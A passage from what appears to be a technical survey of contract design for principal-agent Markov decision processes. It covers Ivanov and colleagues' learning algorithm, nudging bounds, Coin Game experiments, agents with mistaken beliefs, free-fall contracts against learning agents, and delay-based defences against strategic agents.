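When the principal's contract policy is fixed, the agent faces an ordinary MDP whose states each combine a task state with the contract offered there. He can therefore work out a reply to any contract the principal might offer now, while expecting her to follow her current policy later. When the agent's replies are fixed, the principal also faces an ordinary MDP, in which her actions are the contracts and his replies determine what each contract leads to.

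The algorithm goes back and forth between these two problems. It starts from any contract policy, such as paying nothing, and each round has two parts:

1. Find the agent's best reply to the current policy, in every state and for every contract the principal could offer there.
2. Find the principal's best contract policy against those replies.

It stops when the contracts no longer change. In the changed example, with the difficult repair after a failure, this takes two rounds.

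| | Payment for success at the start | In the success state | On the repair | Principal expects | Principal gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paying nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0.477 |
| After round 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.986 | 0.430 |
| After round 2 | 1.2 | 1 | 3 | 0.806 | 0.806 |

In round 1 the agent expects no later payments, so the principal concludes that a payment of 1 will make him work at the start. But she also adds payments for the second job, and the rent from the repair then leads him to take the free action at the start. In round 2 he takes the rents into account when he responds, so she raises the first payment to 1.2.

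The contracts for the last step are correct after one round, because no steps follow it. Those for the step before are correct after two, and so on back to the start. With the steps numbered from 0 to T, Ivanov and colleagues prove that the algorithm reaches a subgame-perfect equilibrium in at most T + 1 rounds, one for each step. In effect, it carries out the backward pass without needing a list of which states come last. The advantage is that each half of a round is a standard reinforcement learning problem that can be solved by trial and error, without knowing the transition probabilities.

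### Does every round bring the values closer?

Ivanov and colleagues also claim that each round is a contraction, meaning that it shrinks the largest gap between any two estimates of the principal's values. They prove that the rounds always end at the same values, then apply a converse of Banach's fixed-point theorem by Constantinos Daskalakis and colleagues (2018). But that theorem guarantees only that such a procedure contracts under some measure of distance, and in this case that measure isn't the largest gap.

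In the base example, two estimates can differ only in the failure state, with a payment of 1 valued slightly above no payment in the first and slightly below it in the second. An agent who expects to be paid 1 after a failure won't work at the start for 0.95, but an agent who expects nothing will. After one round, the principal's estimated value of offering 0.95 at the start is therefore 0.561 under the first estimate and 1.045 under the second. The gap between the original estimates can be arbitrarily small, so the round is not a contraction in the sense claimed.

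The advice that one can stop early and still benefit from steady improvement depends on this claim, but the limit of T + 1 rounds does not. The later contracts become correct first, but the principal's payoff can fall along the way. In the table, she would have done better by paying nothing than by stopping after round 1.

If the task never ends, there is no last step to start from, and the rounds may never settle. Ivanov and colleagues give an example with two states, in which effort raises the chance of moving to the other state from 0.1 to 0.9. Each move is worth 1.5 to the principal. Effort costs the agent 1 in the first state and 2 in the second, and both players discount the future by 10 percent per step. Starting from no payments, the principal offers 1.25 for leaving the first state. The agent can now expect this payment whenever he is in the first state, so he is more reluctant to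 leave it, and the payment needed rises to about 1.65. That is more than the move is worth to the principal, so she goes back to paying nothing and the cycle repeats.

### Learning the values from experience

Q-learning estimates the value of each action in each state, meaning the total reward a player can expect from taking that action and choosing well afterwards. After every step, it moves the estimate towards the reward just received plus the estimated value of the next state. Deep Q-learning uses a neural network to represent the estimates, so experience in one state also improves the estimates for similar states.

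The agent's values depend on the contract, and there are infinitely many contracts. Ivanov and colleagues get around this by splitting his value for an action into two parts:

Q(s, a; x) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) x(s′) + Q̄(s, a).

The first part is the payment he expects at this step, which is easy to calculate for any contract. The second is the negative of the action's net cost from the backward pass. The agent's network only has to learn Q̄, and it takes only the state as input.

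A second network estimates what the principal can get by inducing each action as cheaply as possible. Training goes as follows:

1. The principal recommends an action, usually the one with the highest estimate but sometimes a random one.
2. The task moves on as if the agent had followed the recommendation, and the program stores the result.
3. For a random sample of stored steps, a linear program finds the least-payment contracts for the recommended action and for the one that would come next. It is the same program as in the backward pass, but with the learned Q̄ in place of exact values.
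4. The principal's estimate moves towards her reward, minus the payment, plus her estimate for the next state.
5. The agent's estimate moves towards minus his cost, plus the payment he can expect at the next state, plus Q̄ there.

Both networks learn at the same time rather than in turn. This is faster, but the T + 1 result no longer strictly applies.

The principal has a much easier learning problem in this scheme than in the work of Wu and colleagues, where she infers what to pay from how the agent responds to her offers. Here the linear program uses the agent's estimated values directly. It also needs the outcome probabilities, but a third network can be trained to predict them. Ivanov and colleagues found that using this network made no difference in a setting where the probabilities were the same in every state. They accept that access to the agent's values is a limitation and confine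 it to training. They then fix the principal's policy and test it on an agent whose calculations she cannot see.

### Small errors and extra payments

The test matters because the linear program leaves the estimated agent exactly indifferent. As with the one-step contracts, a payment even slightly too low can cost the principal most of her profit from that step, even if the estimates are accurate on average.

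Nudging shifts the payments to the safe side. If every estimate of the agent's value is within E of the truth, the estimated difference between two actions is within 2E. The principal can therefore make sure of the intended action by requiring it to look better than the others by at least 2E. Ivanov and colleagues conclude that her total loss, without discounting, is at most

2D + 2(E₀ + E₁ + … + E_T) / d,

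where D is the accumulated error in her own values and Eₜ is the accumulated error in the agent's values from step t onwards. The number d measures how clearly the outcomes distinguish the actions. With two outcomes it is p₁ − p₀.

This bound counts the extra payment at each step only once, but a nudge at a later step also raises the agent's rent there, which can push up the earlier payments. Suppose effort raises the chance of success from 0.8 to 0.9, the agent has nothing to do after a success, and the estimates may be off by 0.001 at each of two steps. The margins are then 0.004 at the first step and 0.002 at the second. After a failure, the payment for success rises by 0.002 / 0.1 = 0.02, and the agent's rent by 0.018. The first payment has to cover this rent as well as its own margin, so it rises by (0.004 + 0.018) / 0.1 = 0.22. If success is valuable enough that the principal keeps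 inducing effort, the nudges cost her about 0.2 in expectation, whereas the bound is only 0.06.

Nudging still secures the agent's compliance, but it can be much more expensive than Ivanov and colleagues calculate. In a longer task, each nudge can increase the nudges needed at earlier steps. The same mechanism produces the exponential term in Wu and colleagues' regret bound.

### Random game trees

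The first experiment simulates a project with ten stages. Each stage ends in a good or bad outcome and the project then branches, so there are 1,023 states. The agent has a costly action that leads to the good outcome with probability 0.9 and a free one that leads to the bad outcome with probability 0.9. Costs and rewards are random and vary by state, averaging 0.25 and 0.5 respectively. In equilibrium, the principal induces the costly action in about 60 percent of the states.

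Ivanov and colleagues generated three such trees and trained the networks five times on each, for 160,000 steps per run. They then tested the principal's policy on an "oracle" agent, who calculates his best reply exactly. The principal's utility came within about 2 percent of its equilibrium value without nudging, and she recommended the equilibrium action in about 90 percent of the states. The agent's utility differed from its equilibrium value by a similar absolute amount, sometimes above and sometimes below.

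Ivanov and colleagues suggest that the loss was small because the wrong recommendations were probably in states that the project seldom reaches or where the choice matters little. This is plausible, since half of all the states belong to the last stage and each run visits only one of those. But it doesn't explain why errors in the payments did so little harm. Roughly half of the payments were probably slightly too low, which should lead an exact optimiser to take the free action. The paper reports how often the recommendation was right but not how often the oracle agent followed it, so it is hard to tell why the policy performed so well.

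The trees are small enough to solve exactly with the backward pass, so Ivanov and colleagues used it to compute the equilibrium values for comparison. The experiment therefore shows that the networks can reproduce a known answer, but it gives little evidence about tasks too large for the exact method.

### The Coin Game

In the larger experiment, a red and a blue agent collect red and blue coins on a 7 by 7 grid for 50 steps. Each agent gets a reward of 1 for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for a coin of the other colour. Their combined reward is highest if each leaves the other's coins alone, but selfish agents take whatever coins are near. This makes the game a sequential social dilemma, in which agents that each pursue their own reward end up worse off than if they cooperated.

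The principal here is an outsider who wants to maximise the agents' total reward, which Ivanov and colleagues call social welfare, while paying them as little as possible. Her objective gives welfare ten times the weight of payments. She sees both agents' actions and can pay for them directly, so the game has no hidden actions. Of the two experiments, only the one with trees tests payment by results.

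Multiple agents create a different difficulty, which Ivanov and colleagues illustrate with the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each get 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 0. If the principal adds 1 to each player's reward when both cooperate, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium, but mutual defection remains one too, and learning agents may end up at either. If she also promises 2 to a lone cooperator, cooperating is at least as good as defecting whatever the other player does. She doesn't have to pay this extra 2 as long as both cooperate.

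In the Coin Game, exact contracts of this kind would have to depend on everything the other agent might do later. Ivanov and colleagues simplify the problem by assuming during training that each agent either follows the recommendations for a whole episode or ignores them throughout. The principal then pays an agent who follows a recommendation the amount she estimates he gives up by doing so. To test the contracts, the researchers trained two new agents from scratch, each pursuing his own reward plus the payments.

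During training, the principal found a joint policy as good as that of fully cooperative agents while paying the agents just over 30 percent of social welfare. Welfare and payments stayed close to these levels with the new agents, who followed her recommendations in 80 to 90 percent of the states in an average episode. Ivanov and colleagues also compared what an agent earned under his own learned policy with what he earned under the recommended one. The two amounts were about equal on average, whether or not the other agent followed the recommendations.

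Ivanov and colleagues also tested a simpler, hand-written scheme, adapted from *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2023), that pays each agent a fixed share of the other's reward. They set the share so that the total subsidy matched that of the learned contracts, and welfare was considerably lower. With a share of about 0.3, a blue agent standing beside a red coin can take it for 0.2 now or get 0.3 whenever the red agent collects it, so it has little incentive to wait. The scheme also pays the blue agent for red coins on the far side of the grid that it would never have gone after.

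The results on a 3 by 3 grid with 20 steps were worse, although that game is simpler. The new agents fell short of the best possible welfare and found policies that earned them 5 to 10 percent more than the recommended ones. The learned contracts did no better than the fixed share. Ivanov and colleagues suspect that the all-or-nothing assumption made in training caused this. They then raised the payments by 10 percent of social welfare, about a third more than the principal had estimated was necessary. Welfare reached the best possible level, and the agents followed about 90 percent of the recommendations, up from 80. The fixed share still fell short after the same increase. Ivanov and colleagues chose the round figure of 10 percent after the first contracts failed, rather than deriving it from the theory of nudging.

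Even the larger game is small. With one coin on the grid at a time, the coin and the two agents can be arranged in fewer than 250,000 ways. Every run took between thirty minutes and an hour on a desktop computer.

### Contracts without an outside principal

Christoffersen and colleagues' original scheme has no principal. Before the game begins, one agent proposes a contract that moves reward between the agents depending on what they do, and any other agent can veto it. If they all accept, it binds them for the whole game. Christoffersen and colleagues use a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the players get −1 each if both cooperate and −2 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and a lone cooperator −3. If a contract moves 1.5 in reward from any defector to the other player, a lone defector and a lone cooperator each get −1.5. Cooperating is then better whatever the other player does.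 Both players accept the contract because they get −1 each with it and −2 each without it.

They prove that if the agents can write sufficiently detailed contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximises the agents' total reward. A principal in a PAMDP cannot always achieve this, because the agent's rent may stop her from inducing an action that is worth its cost. The proof relies on two conditions that the PAMDP rules out. First, contracts can require an agent to pay as much as everything he could earn from the game. Second, contracts can depend on the actions themselves, or on the next state alone if that state always reveals who deviated. The agent who proposes the contract takes the whole gain, leaving the others no better off than without one.

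Christoffersen and colleagues tested their training procedure on groups of two, four and eight agents in five games. Two were one-shot games, and the others simulated traffic, pollution and the harvesting of a shared resource. In the pollution game, agents eat apples that grow only if someone cleans a nearby river, and a contract sets a price for each polluted square that an agent cleans. They report that the procedure did about as well as a single controller trained to run all the agents, and sometimes better. Nothing could outperform a perfect controller, so where the contracts did better, the controller had not finished learning. Ivanov and colleagues point out that the designers had already decided what the contract would reward, so the agents only had to agree on the amount.

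### One contract for unequal agents

The two agents in Ivanov and colleagues' Coin Game are equally capable. *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2026) lets them differ in a hidden skill that multiplies whatever they collect. The principal must offer both agents the same linear contract, but at every step she can change the share of the reward it pays. Acting has a fixed cost, and either agent may refuse the contract. To make the outcome fairer, Tłuczek and colleagues subtract a penalty from the principal's objective for differences in accumulated wealth among the principal and the two agents.

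They compared this with a principal who learns to maximise her own profit and with one who always gives the agents two thirds. The tests used a modified Coin Game and a small simulated economy in which two agents gather materials, trade them and build houses. The figures are averages over five runs.

| | Coin Game, total wealth | Coin Game, poorest party | Economy, total wealth | Economy, poorest party |
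|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 3.4 | −0.2 | 134.5 | 17.7 |
| Fixed share of two thirds | 45.5 | 11.2 | 180.7 | 38.3 |
| Inequality penalty, best setting | 45.5 | 14.7 | 306.4 | 75.5 |
| Inequality penalty, other two settings | 44.6–44.7 | 13.3–14.1 | 152.3–173.7 | 32.4–33.1 |

In the Coin Game, the penalty made the poorest party better off than the fixed share did, and it reduced total wealth little or not at all. The evidence from the economy is weaker. One setting of the penalty did far better than everything else, but its results varied a lot between runs. The other two settings did worse than the fixed share on both measures.

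The collapse of the profit-seeking principal in the Coin Game looks more like a failure of learning than a result of greed. The totals imply that she earned at most 3.8 on average, whereas a fixed share of two thirds would have left her at least 11.2. Tłuczek and colleagues explain that this can happen if she learns faster than the agents, because she cuts their share to nothing before they have learned to refuse, leaving them no reason to take part. To prevent this, they had her learn much more slowly than the agents, but that was evidently not enough in the Coin Game. Ivanov and colleagues avoid the problem because their linear program never offers less than the agent's estimated values require.

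### Training one network for many contract problems

All of these methods must be retrained when the costs or rewards change. Thoma, Piliouras and Marris (2026), in *Deep Incentive Design with Differentiable Equilibrium Blocks*, instead train a single network that takes a game's description as input and outputs the incentives. A second network, trained beforehand, predicts how the players will respond. Since one can calculate how its prediction changes with the incentives, ordinary gradient methods can improve the first network directly. Thoma and colleagues apply the approach to contracts with several agents, scheduling jobs on machines, and finding payoffs that lead to a given equilibrium. One network handles games with 2 to 16 actions per player.

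They make the response change gradually by letting each player settle for slightly less than its best, even if it might gain a small amount ε by acting differently. This removes the sudden jump at the point of indifference during training, but an exact optimiser would still switch actions to gain ε. A principal using such contracts would therefore need a margin, for the same reason as in Ivanov and colleagues' tests. The games also last only one step, so the players have no later rents to consider.

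## Agents that misjudge the environment, learn or strategise

The methods described so far assume that the agent knows the environment and chooses his best response to the current contracts. A real agent may be wrong about what his actions achieve, may still be learning which action pays best, or may choose today's action to influence next month's contract. In each case, the principal will misread the data she collects if she assumes that every choice is a best response.

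### Paying an agent with false beliefs

Yılmaz and colleagues study a PAMDP in which the agent's transition probabilities differ from the true ones. Write P for the true probabilities and P̂ for the agent's. If the principal knows both, her linear program for inducing action *a* in state s becomes

minimise Σ P(s′ | s, a) x(s′)

subject to Σ P̂(s′ | s, a) [x(s′) + Û(s′)] − c(s, a) ≥ Σ P̂(s′ | s, a′) [x(s′) + Û(s′)] − c(s, a′) for every other action a′,

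with payments that are never negative. Û is the agent's continuation value, which also depends on his beliefs and may differ from what he will get.

In the one-step example, where effort costs 0.8 and success is worth 14/9, the payment on success is 0.8 divided by the amount the agent believes his effort raises the probability of success.

| The agent's beliefs about success (costly, free) | Payment on success | Agent expects | Agent gets on average | Principal keeps |
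|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 (correct) | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.7, 0.1 | 1.33 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 1.0, 0.0 | 0.80 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.68 |

The principal must pay more to motivate an agent who underestimates how much his effort improves results, and that agent ends up better off than he expects. An agent who overestimates the effect will work for less, and in the last row he loses money.

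The principal can gain much more when there are several outcomes to pay for. Suppose some successes are outstanding but worth no more to her than ordinary ones. The costly action leads to an ordinary success with probability 0.85 and an outstanding one with probability 0.05. The free action leads to each with probability 0.05. If the agent's beliefs are correct, she pays 1 for an ordinary success and keeps 0.55 on average. Suppose instead he thinks the costly action raises the chance of an outstanding success to 0.25 and lowers the chance of an ordinary one by the same amount. She can promise 4 for an outstanding success and nothing otherwise. He expects to earn 0.25 × 4 − 0.8 = 0.2 from the costly action, the same as from the free one, so he is willing to take it. On average she pays him only 0.05 × 4 = 0.2, so he loses 0.6 after the cost of the action, while she keeps 1.2, twice the joint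 gain.

The program produces such contracts even if the principal doesn't intend to deceive the agent, because it puts payments where they motivate him most for each unit of money she expects to spend. This favours outcomes whose likelihood he overestimates.

Yılmaz and colleagues found a similar pattern in random problems with five states, three actions and three steps. They drew rewards and costs between 0 and 1, capped payments at 2 and averaged the results over 20 trials. The principal promised more to the mistaken agent than to one who shared the principal's beliefs, but paid him less and earned more. The mistaken agent also expected to earn more than he actually did. Their measure of promised pay adds up every entry in the contract, so a large payment for an unlikely state counts in full.

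A principal doesn't always gain from an agent's mistakes, as the second row of the table shows. Yılmaz and colleagues generated the agent's beliefs at random. With five possible next states, the agent will usually overestimate the likelihood of some of them, which may explain why the principal gained on average.

### Learning what the agent believes

The principal seldom knows the agent's beliefs, so Yılmaz and colleagues have her infer them. She knows the true probabilities and the agent's costs, and she starts with a finite list of candidate beliefs, all equally likely. Each episode then runs as follows:

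1. She draws one candidate at random, using her current probabilities.
2. She computes the least-payment contracts for an agent with those beliefs, working backwards from the last step, and commits to them for the episode.
3. The agent gives his best reply according to his own beliefs, and the true probabilities determine where he ends up.
4. She sees his actions and updates the probabilities of the candidates by Bayes' rule.

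The principal can learn about the agent's beliefs only from his actions, because the states that follow depend on the true probabilities, which she already knows. She therefore needs to see what he did as well as the result, as in the learning schemes of Wu and colleagues. She can rule out any candidate belief that would have led him to choose a different action from the one she saw.

Yılmaz and colleagues ran experiments with 300 candidates in each list and 200 episodes of learning. With three steps per episode, the principal's probabilities settled on the agent's true beliefs for all five lists tested. With one step, she sometimes kept wrong candidates because the agent rarely or never faced the choices that would have ruled them out. Regret was lower when the list contained more candidates close to the truth.

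When Yılmaz and colleagues removed the agent's true beliefs from the list, exact elimination no longer made sense, because even a very good candidate could make a wrong prediction. They instead had the principal update as if the agent chose better actions more often but not always. Several candidates kept some probability throughout. Small differences in beliefs sometimes caused large losses, while candidates further from the truth could do about as well as closer ones. One would expect this when contracts leave the agent almost indifferent between actions, because an error matters only if it changes his choice.

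The regret figures need some caution. Yılmaz and colleagues add up absolute differences from the principal's optimal value because her value sometimes exceeded it, which shouldn't happen with a true optimum. One possible reason is that contracts fixed in advance can beat their benchmark, which comes from the backward pass. Another is that their formula seems to value each contract using the actions that the estimated beliefs predict, which may differ from those the agent takes. They offer no theoretical guarantee for the method.

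### What accepting a contract means

In this model, the agent rejects a contract by choosing an action that ends the task and leaves both sides with nothing. Any other action counts as acceptance. When the agent can misjudge the environment, acceptance shows only that he expects the contract to leave him no worse off, whereas economists usually take it as a sign that it does. The agent who hopes for outstanding successes, for example, accepts and loses 0.6 each time.

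The agent's behaviour would not alert the principal, because he always accepts and always works. But she knows his costs, so over many episodes she could notice that her payments do not cover them. The agent could notice too. He believes that one job in four brings the payment of 4, so after ten jobs he would expect to have received it two or three times. The actual chance that he has not received it at all is about 60 percent. In the model of Yılmaz and colleagues, he nevertheless keeps his beliefs for all 200 episodes. A contract that relies on such a mistake is unlikely to last with an agent who learns from his pay.

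### Paying a learning agent and then stopping

A learning agent can be exploited in a different way. *Contracting with a Learning Agent* (Guruganesh, Kolumbus and colleagues, 2024) studies a one-step contract problem repeated T times. The agent uses a no-regret algorithm, which means that in the long run his average payoff is no lower than if he had always taken the best single action. The paper concentrates on mean-based algorithms, which rarely choose an action whose total payoff so far is well below that of another. Many standard learning methods are mean-based.

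Their example has three actions. The first is free and always fails, the second costs 1/6 and succeeds half the time, and the third costs 1/2 and always succeeds. Success is worth 1 to the principal. If she offers the same contract in every round, she can pay 1/3 for success to induce the second action or 2/3 to induce the third. Either way, her expected profit is 1/3 per round, or 400 over 1,200 rounds.

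Suppose she instead pays slightly more than 2/3 for the first 600 rounds and nothing afterwards. The table gives the totals, ignoring the small amount above 2/3.

| Round | Second action would have earned | Third action would have earned | Agent has earned | Principal has earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| 900 | 50 | −50 | 50 | 350 |
| 1,200 | 0 | −200 | 0 | 500 |

The agent uses the third action while she pays. Once she stops, each further round lowers the third action's total by 1/2 and the second's by 1/6, so the third soon falls behind. He then switches to the second action and stays with it while its total is above zero, which is what he would have earned by doing nothing. The second action would have earned him 100 while she was paying, so its total takes 600 unpaid rounds to reach zero. During that time he produces a success every other round for no pay.

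Guruganesh and colleagues call this a free-fall contract. They prove that some contract of this form is optimal against a mean-based agent, and that the principal can compute it efficiently, when the only outcomes are success and failure or when she uses only linear contracts. If she can vary the payments for many outcomes separately, more complicated schemes may do better.

The free fall is profitable only if the agent has an action between the costly one and the free one. If the principal overpaid and then stopped in the example with only a costly and a free action, she would get no more costly work for her money than by paying 1 on success throughout, and she would still keep 0.5 per round. With three actions, she gains because the agent spends time on the second action while his average pay falls from 2/3 to 1/3.

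The principal also has to know when the relationship will end. If it lasted only 600 rounds, she would earn no more than with a fixed contract. If it lasted 2,400 and she never paid again, the agent would stop working after 1,200 and she would be left with 500 instead of 800. Guruganesh and colleagues prove that her guaranteed advantage over the best fixed contract shrinks towards zero as the range of possible lengths widens, but never reaches it.

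The agent ends with nothing in this example, whereas a fixed payment of 2/3 would have earned him 200. But agents do not always lose from a changing contract. Guruganesh and colleagues show that both sides gain from it in a substantial class of problems, and by an unlimited factor in some of them.

A learning agent also makes a principal's tests of his costs unreliable. If she took his choices after round 600 as best replies, she would conclude that the second action costs him nothing. He can also be slow to respond when pay is introduced. After 600 rounds without pay, the second action's total payoff would be 100 below that of doing nothing. A new offer of 1/2 for success would close that gap by only 1/12 per round, so an agent who weighs all past rounds equally would ignore a worthwhile offer for 1,200 rounds.

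Researchers can avoid this in an experiment by fixing the agent's behaviour first. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026), a principal learns which of 21 linear contracts to offer an agent that has finished training and no longer changes. The tasks involve mathematics problems and pairs of language models. After 3,000 episodes, the principal's chosen share was close to the theoretical one. This shows that she can learn against a stable agent, but the experiment does not test what happens when both learn at once. *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) credits Liu and Ratliff (2024) with nearly optimal regret bounds for a principal whose agents estimate their own rewards and may explore as they like.

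### How the agent's regret limits the principal's gain

The agent in the free-fall example has no regret in the ordinary sense, because he ends with zero and no single action, taken in all 1,200 rounds, would have given him more. But he would have saved 100 by doing nothing each time he chose the second action. Swap regret measures this kind of loss, which is how much he could have gained by replacing one action with another wherever he used it. An algorithm with no swap regret would have kept him from working unpaid for so long.

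Lin and Chen (2025), in *Generalized Principal-Agent Problem with a Learning Agent*, measure how much this matters. Let U\* be the principal's best average utility against an agent who always gives his best reply. If the agent's total regret over T rounds is Reg(T), she can get at least

U\* − O(√(Reg(T)/T)).

If his total swap regret is SReg(T), she can get at most

U\* + O(SReg(T)/T).

The O stands for a constant factor. If the agent's total regret of either kind is 100 over 10,000 rounds, its average regret is 0.01 per round. The principal may then fall short by an amount of order 0.1, while her gain from an agent with low swap regret is at most of order 0.01. The second bound does not hold against a mean-based agent, from whom she may gain a fixed amount in every round, as in the example above.

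The square root in the first bound comes from a trade-off in how much extra the principal pays. Suppose she pays enough to make the intended action better for the agent than any other by a margin m. If the agent loses δ per round on average, he can choose wrongly in at most a share δ/m of the rounds. A larger margin costs her more, but a smaller one allows more wrong choices, each of which may do her a lot of harm. The best margin is about √δ, which gives her a loss of the same order. Bollini and colleagues' repair for almost incentive-compatible contracts involves the same trade-off.

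Lin and Chen's upper bound also requires that the agent have no private information. Earlier work showed that in auctions, where only the buyer knows what the goods are worth to him, a seller can sometimes exploit even a buyer with no swap regret. A principal who does not know the agent's costs is closer to the auction case, so the bound may not hold there.

### Planning within an episode and across episodes

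A mean-based agent looks only at the past. An agent can look ahead in two ways, and the term "far-sighted" tends not to distinguish between them.

In a PAMDP, the agent plans within an episode. For example, he may deliberately fail at the first job to reach a repair that pays a higher rent. The contracts are fixed before he starts, so he simply responds to the terms on offer, and the principal can predict his choice. Wu and colleagues call their agent long-lived, but he plans only to the end of the episode.

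An agent who returns can also plan across episodes. If the principal learns from his behaviour, he may turn down a good offer to make her think that his costs are high. He has reason to do this only if she will use his choice to set contracts that he will face himself, but it can happen even when each episode has a single step.

One could describe the whole relationship as a single very long episode in which the agent plans and the principal's learning rule is a history-dependent contract policy. But the principal would have to choose the rule before knowing the agent's costs, so she couldn't compute his best reply as she does in a PAMDP.

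### Why binary search fails

An agent who returns every round can inflate his pay in a binary search by lying once, without declining every offer. Suppose the principal can pay for the action itself and the agent's cost is 0.3. She first offers 0.5. An honest agent accepts and earns 0.2, but the next offer is 0.25, which is too little for him to work. If he declines the first offer instead, she concludes that his cost is above 0.5 and offers 0.75, which he accepts, earning 0.45. He can tell the truth from then on. The offers fall towards 0.5 but never below it, so he earns at least 0.2 in every later round.

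One lie is enough to mislead a binary search permanently, because the search never returns to the half it has ruled out. Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2014), in *Revenue Optimization in Posted-Price Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, make this point about a seller who is learning what a repeat buyer will pay. Their buyer lies to lower the price, whereas an agent lies to raise his pay.

Ordinary regret can be low even when a strategic agent makes the principal overpay. If the agent declines everything below 0.9, then 0.9 looks like the best fixed payment in hindsight. A principal who learns to offer it has almost no regret, yet she overpays by 0.6 in every round. *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) therefore defines strategic regret, which compares the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would have earned if the buyer had been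 honest.

They also find a limit that no learning method can overcome. Let γ be the agent's discount factor, so that he values a payoff in the next round at γ times the same payoff now. His effective horizon is then roughly

T_γ = 1/(1 − γ),

which is 10 rounds if γ is 0.9 and 100 if it is 0.99. Some buyers cause the seller a strategic regret of at least T_γ/12, whatever she does. If the buyer does not discount at all, his horizon is the full T rounds and her regret grows in proportion to T. She can learn only from someone less patient than herself. Amin and colleagues consider this realistic in online advertising, where an advertiser wants to reach a customer soon after the customer has looked at a product. It is less obviously true of an employee or a contractor who plans to stay for years.

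### Making lies expensive

Amin and colleagues propose that the seller start high, lower the price a little after each refusal and keep the first price the buyer accepts. In the contract problem, the principal would start low and raise her offers slowly. An agent who held out for much more than his cost would have to forgo many rounds of profitable work. But the principal loses profit during this slow search even if the agent is honest, and Mohri and Muñoz Medina prove that no scheme of this kind can have regret below order √T.

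The principal can keep a fast search but repeat every rejected price for r rounds before changing it. In the example with a cost of 0.3 and γ = 0.9, the agent no longer gains by declining the opening offer of 0.5 if she repeats it for 24 rounds, because the higher pay comes too late. He may still decline an offer only slightly above his cost, but this does her little harm. However, she also has to repeat the offers that an honest agent declines. In a search with eight different offers, an honest agent would decline three, so she would go without the work for 72 rounds instead of 3.

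A more general remedy is to delay the use of what she learns. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, study a principal who ignores the most recent D rounds when she chooses her next move. With payoffs between 0 and 1, everything the agent could gain after a delay of D rounds is worth at most γᴰ/(1 − γ) to him now. He therefore gives up no more than a small amount ε in the present if

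D = T_γ log(T_γ/ε),

rounded up. For ε = 0.01, the delays are as follows.

| Discount factor per round | Effective horizon | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 70 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 922 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 11,513 |

If each round were a week-long episode and γ were 0.99, the principal would have to wait almost 18 years before using a reply. Shorter episodes would not help much, because an agent discounts less from one day to the next than from one week to the next, so the delay in calendar time is always several times as long as the period he looks ahead.

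The simplest way to handle a delay is to run D copies of the learning algorithm in turn, which can multiply regret by D. Haghtalab and colleagues reduce this increase by collecting replies in batches. They also point out that the agent's replies are still only approximately optimal, so the learning algorithm has to tolerate small errors. This is hard in contract problems because the principal's profit jumps where the agent switches actions.

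Zuo (2024), in *New Perspectives in Online Contract Design*, avoids the jump by letting the agent choose any level of effort, with costs that rise ever more steeply, so that an almost optimal reply is close to the optimal effort. With two outcomes and linear contracts, the share the principal keeps corresponds to a price and the agent's chance of success to demand. Zuo can therefore apply the delay method from pricing to an agent who underperforms on low pay to get a better offer.

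*Learning to Lead* (Wu, Zhong and Yang, 2025) also uses delays, but in a harder problem, where the agent has private information that changes every round and the principal sees only his reports and her own earnings. She learns his preferences through a kind of binary search on the reports. The delay keeps his lies small enough for the search to work.

| | Problem | Order of strategic regret |
|---|---|---|
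| Amin and colleagues | One buyer with a fixed value | T_γ √T |
| Mohri and Muñoz Medina | One buyer with a fixed value | T_γ |
| Haghtalab and colleagues | Pricing with unknown demand | √T + T_γ |
| Zuo | Linear contracts, two outcomes, continuous effort | √T + T_γ |
| Wu, Zhong and Yang | Private information, hidden actions | √T |

The table leaves out logarithms and constants, and the last row treats the agent's patience as a constant. Over a million rounds with γ = 0.99, T_γ √T is 100,000 and √T + T_γ is 1,100. A well-designed delay therefore adds fairly little to the principal's loss if the relationship lasts far longer than the agent looks ahead. All of these results are for one-step problems, and extending them to a PAMDP by treating each plan for a whole episode as a single action is again impractical.

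### Many small participants

A principal who deals with many agents can also limit how much each one affects later terms. *Learning Optimal Reserve Price against Non-myopic Bidders* (Huang, Liu and Wang, 2018) does this in auctions, using techniques from differential privacy, which limit how much any one person's data can affect a result. A bidder has little reason to distort a bid that hardly changes later prices. The method achieves small regret if no bidder takes part in a constant fraction of the auctions, even when bidders do not discount the future.

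This supports Wu and colleagues' assumption that each agent is too small a part of the traffic to influence what the principal learns, but having many agents isn't enough by itself. If the principal runs a binary search on a thousand identical agents, asking a different one each time, the first can still raise everyone's pay by declining 0.5, and he benefits whenever his turn comes again. To prevent this, she has to base each step on many replies, for instance by making the same offer to 101 agents and following the majority. The search then takes about a hundred times as long, and it works only if the agents are similar and do not coordinate their answers.

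Both remedies require the principal to commit to a way of learning. Under a delay, for example, she has to keep overpaying an agent after discovering that he finds the work easy. Without that commitment, the agent expects her to cut his pay as soon as he reveals that the work is easy, so he hides it, which economists call the ratchet effect. *Turning the Ratchet* (2024) shows that dealing with many agents eases this problem even without a binding commitment. If the principal breaks her promise to one agent, later ones stop revealing anything, and the fear of losing that information can make her keep her promises. The optimal contracts distort the work of every type of agent and pay agents early for revealing what they know.

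A second algorithm by Amin and colleagues suggests a way to detect strategic replies. The seller tries out each price for a while, then charges the best one for the rest of the phase and ignores the buyer's replies during that time. The buyer has no reason to lie when his reply doesn't affect later prices. A principal could likewise compare an agent's replies to the same offer when they affect later contracts and when they don't. An agent with fixed but mistaken beliefs should reply the same way in both cases, and a mean-based learner's replies should follow his past pay. A strategic agent may decline an offer of 0.5 while the principal is testing and accept it afterwards. But if he expects her to use the comparison to set his future contracts, both replies affect those contracts, and he has a reason to decline each time.

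## Applying the model to content platforms, data collection and AI agents

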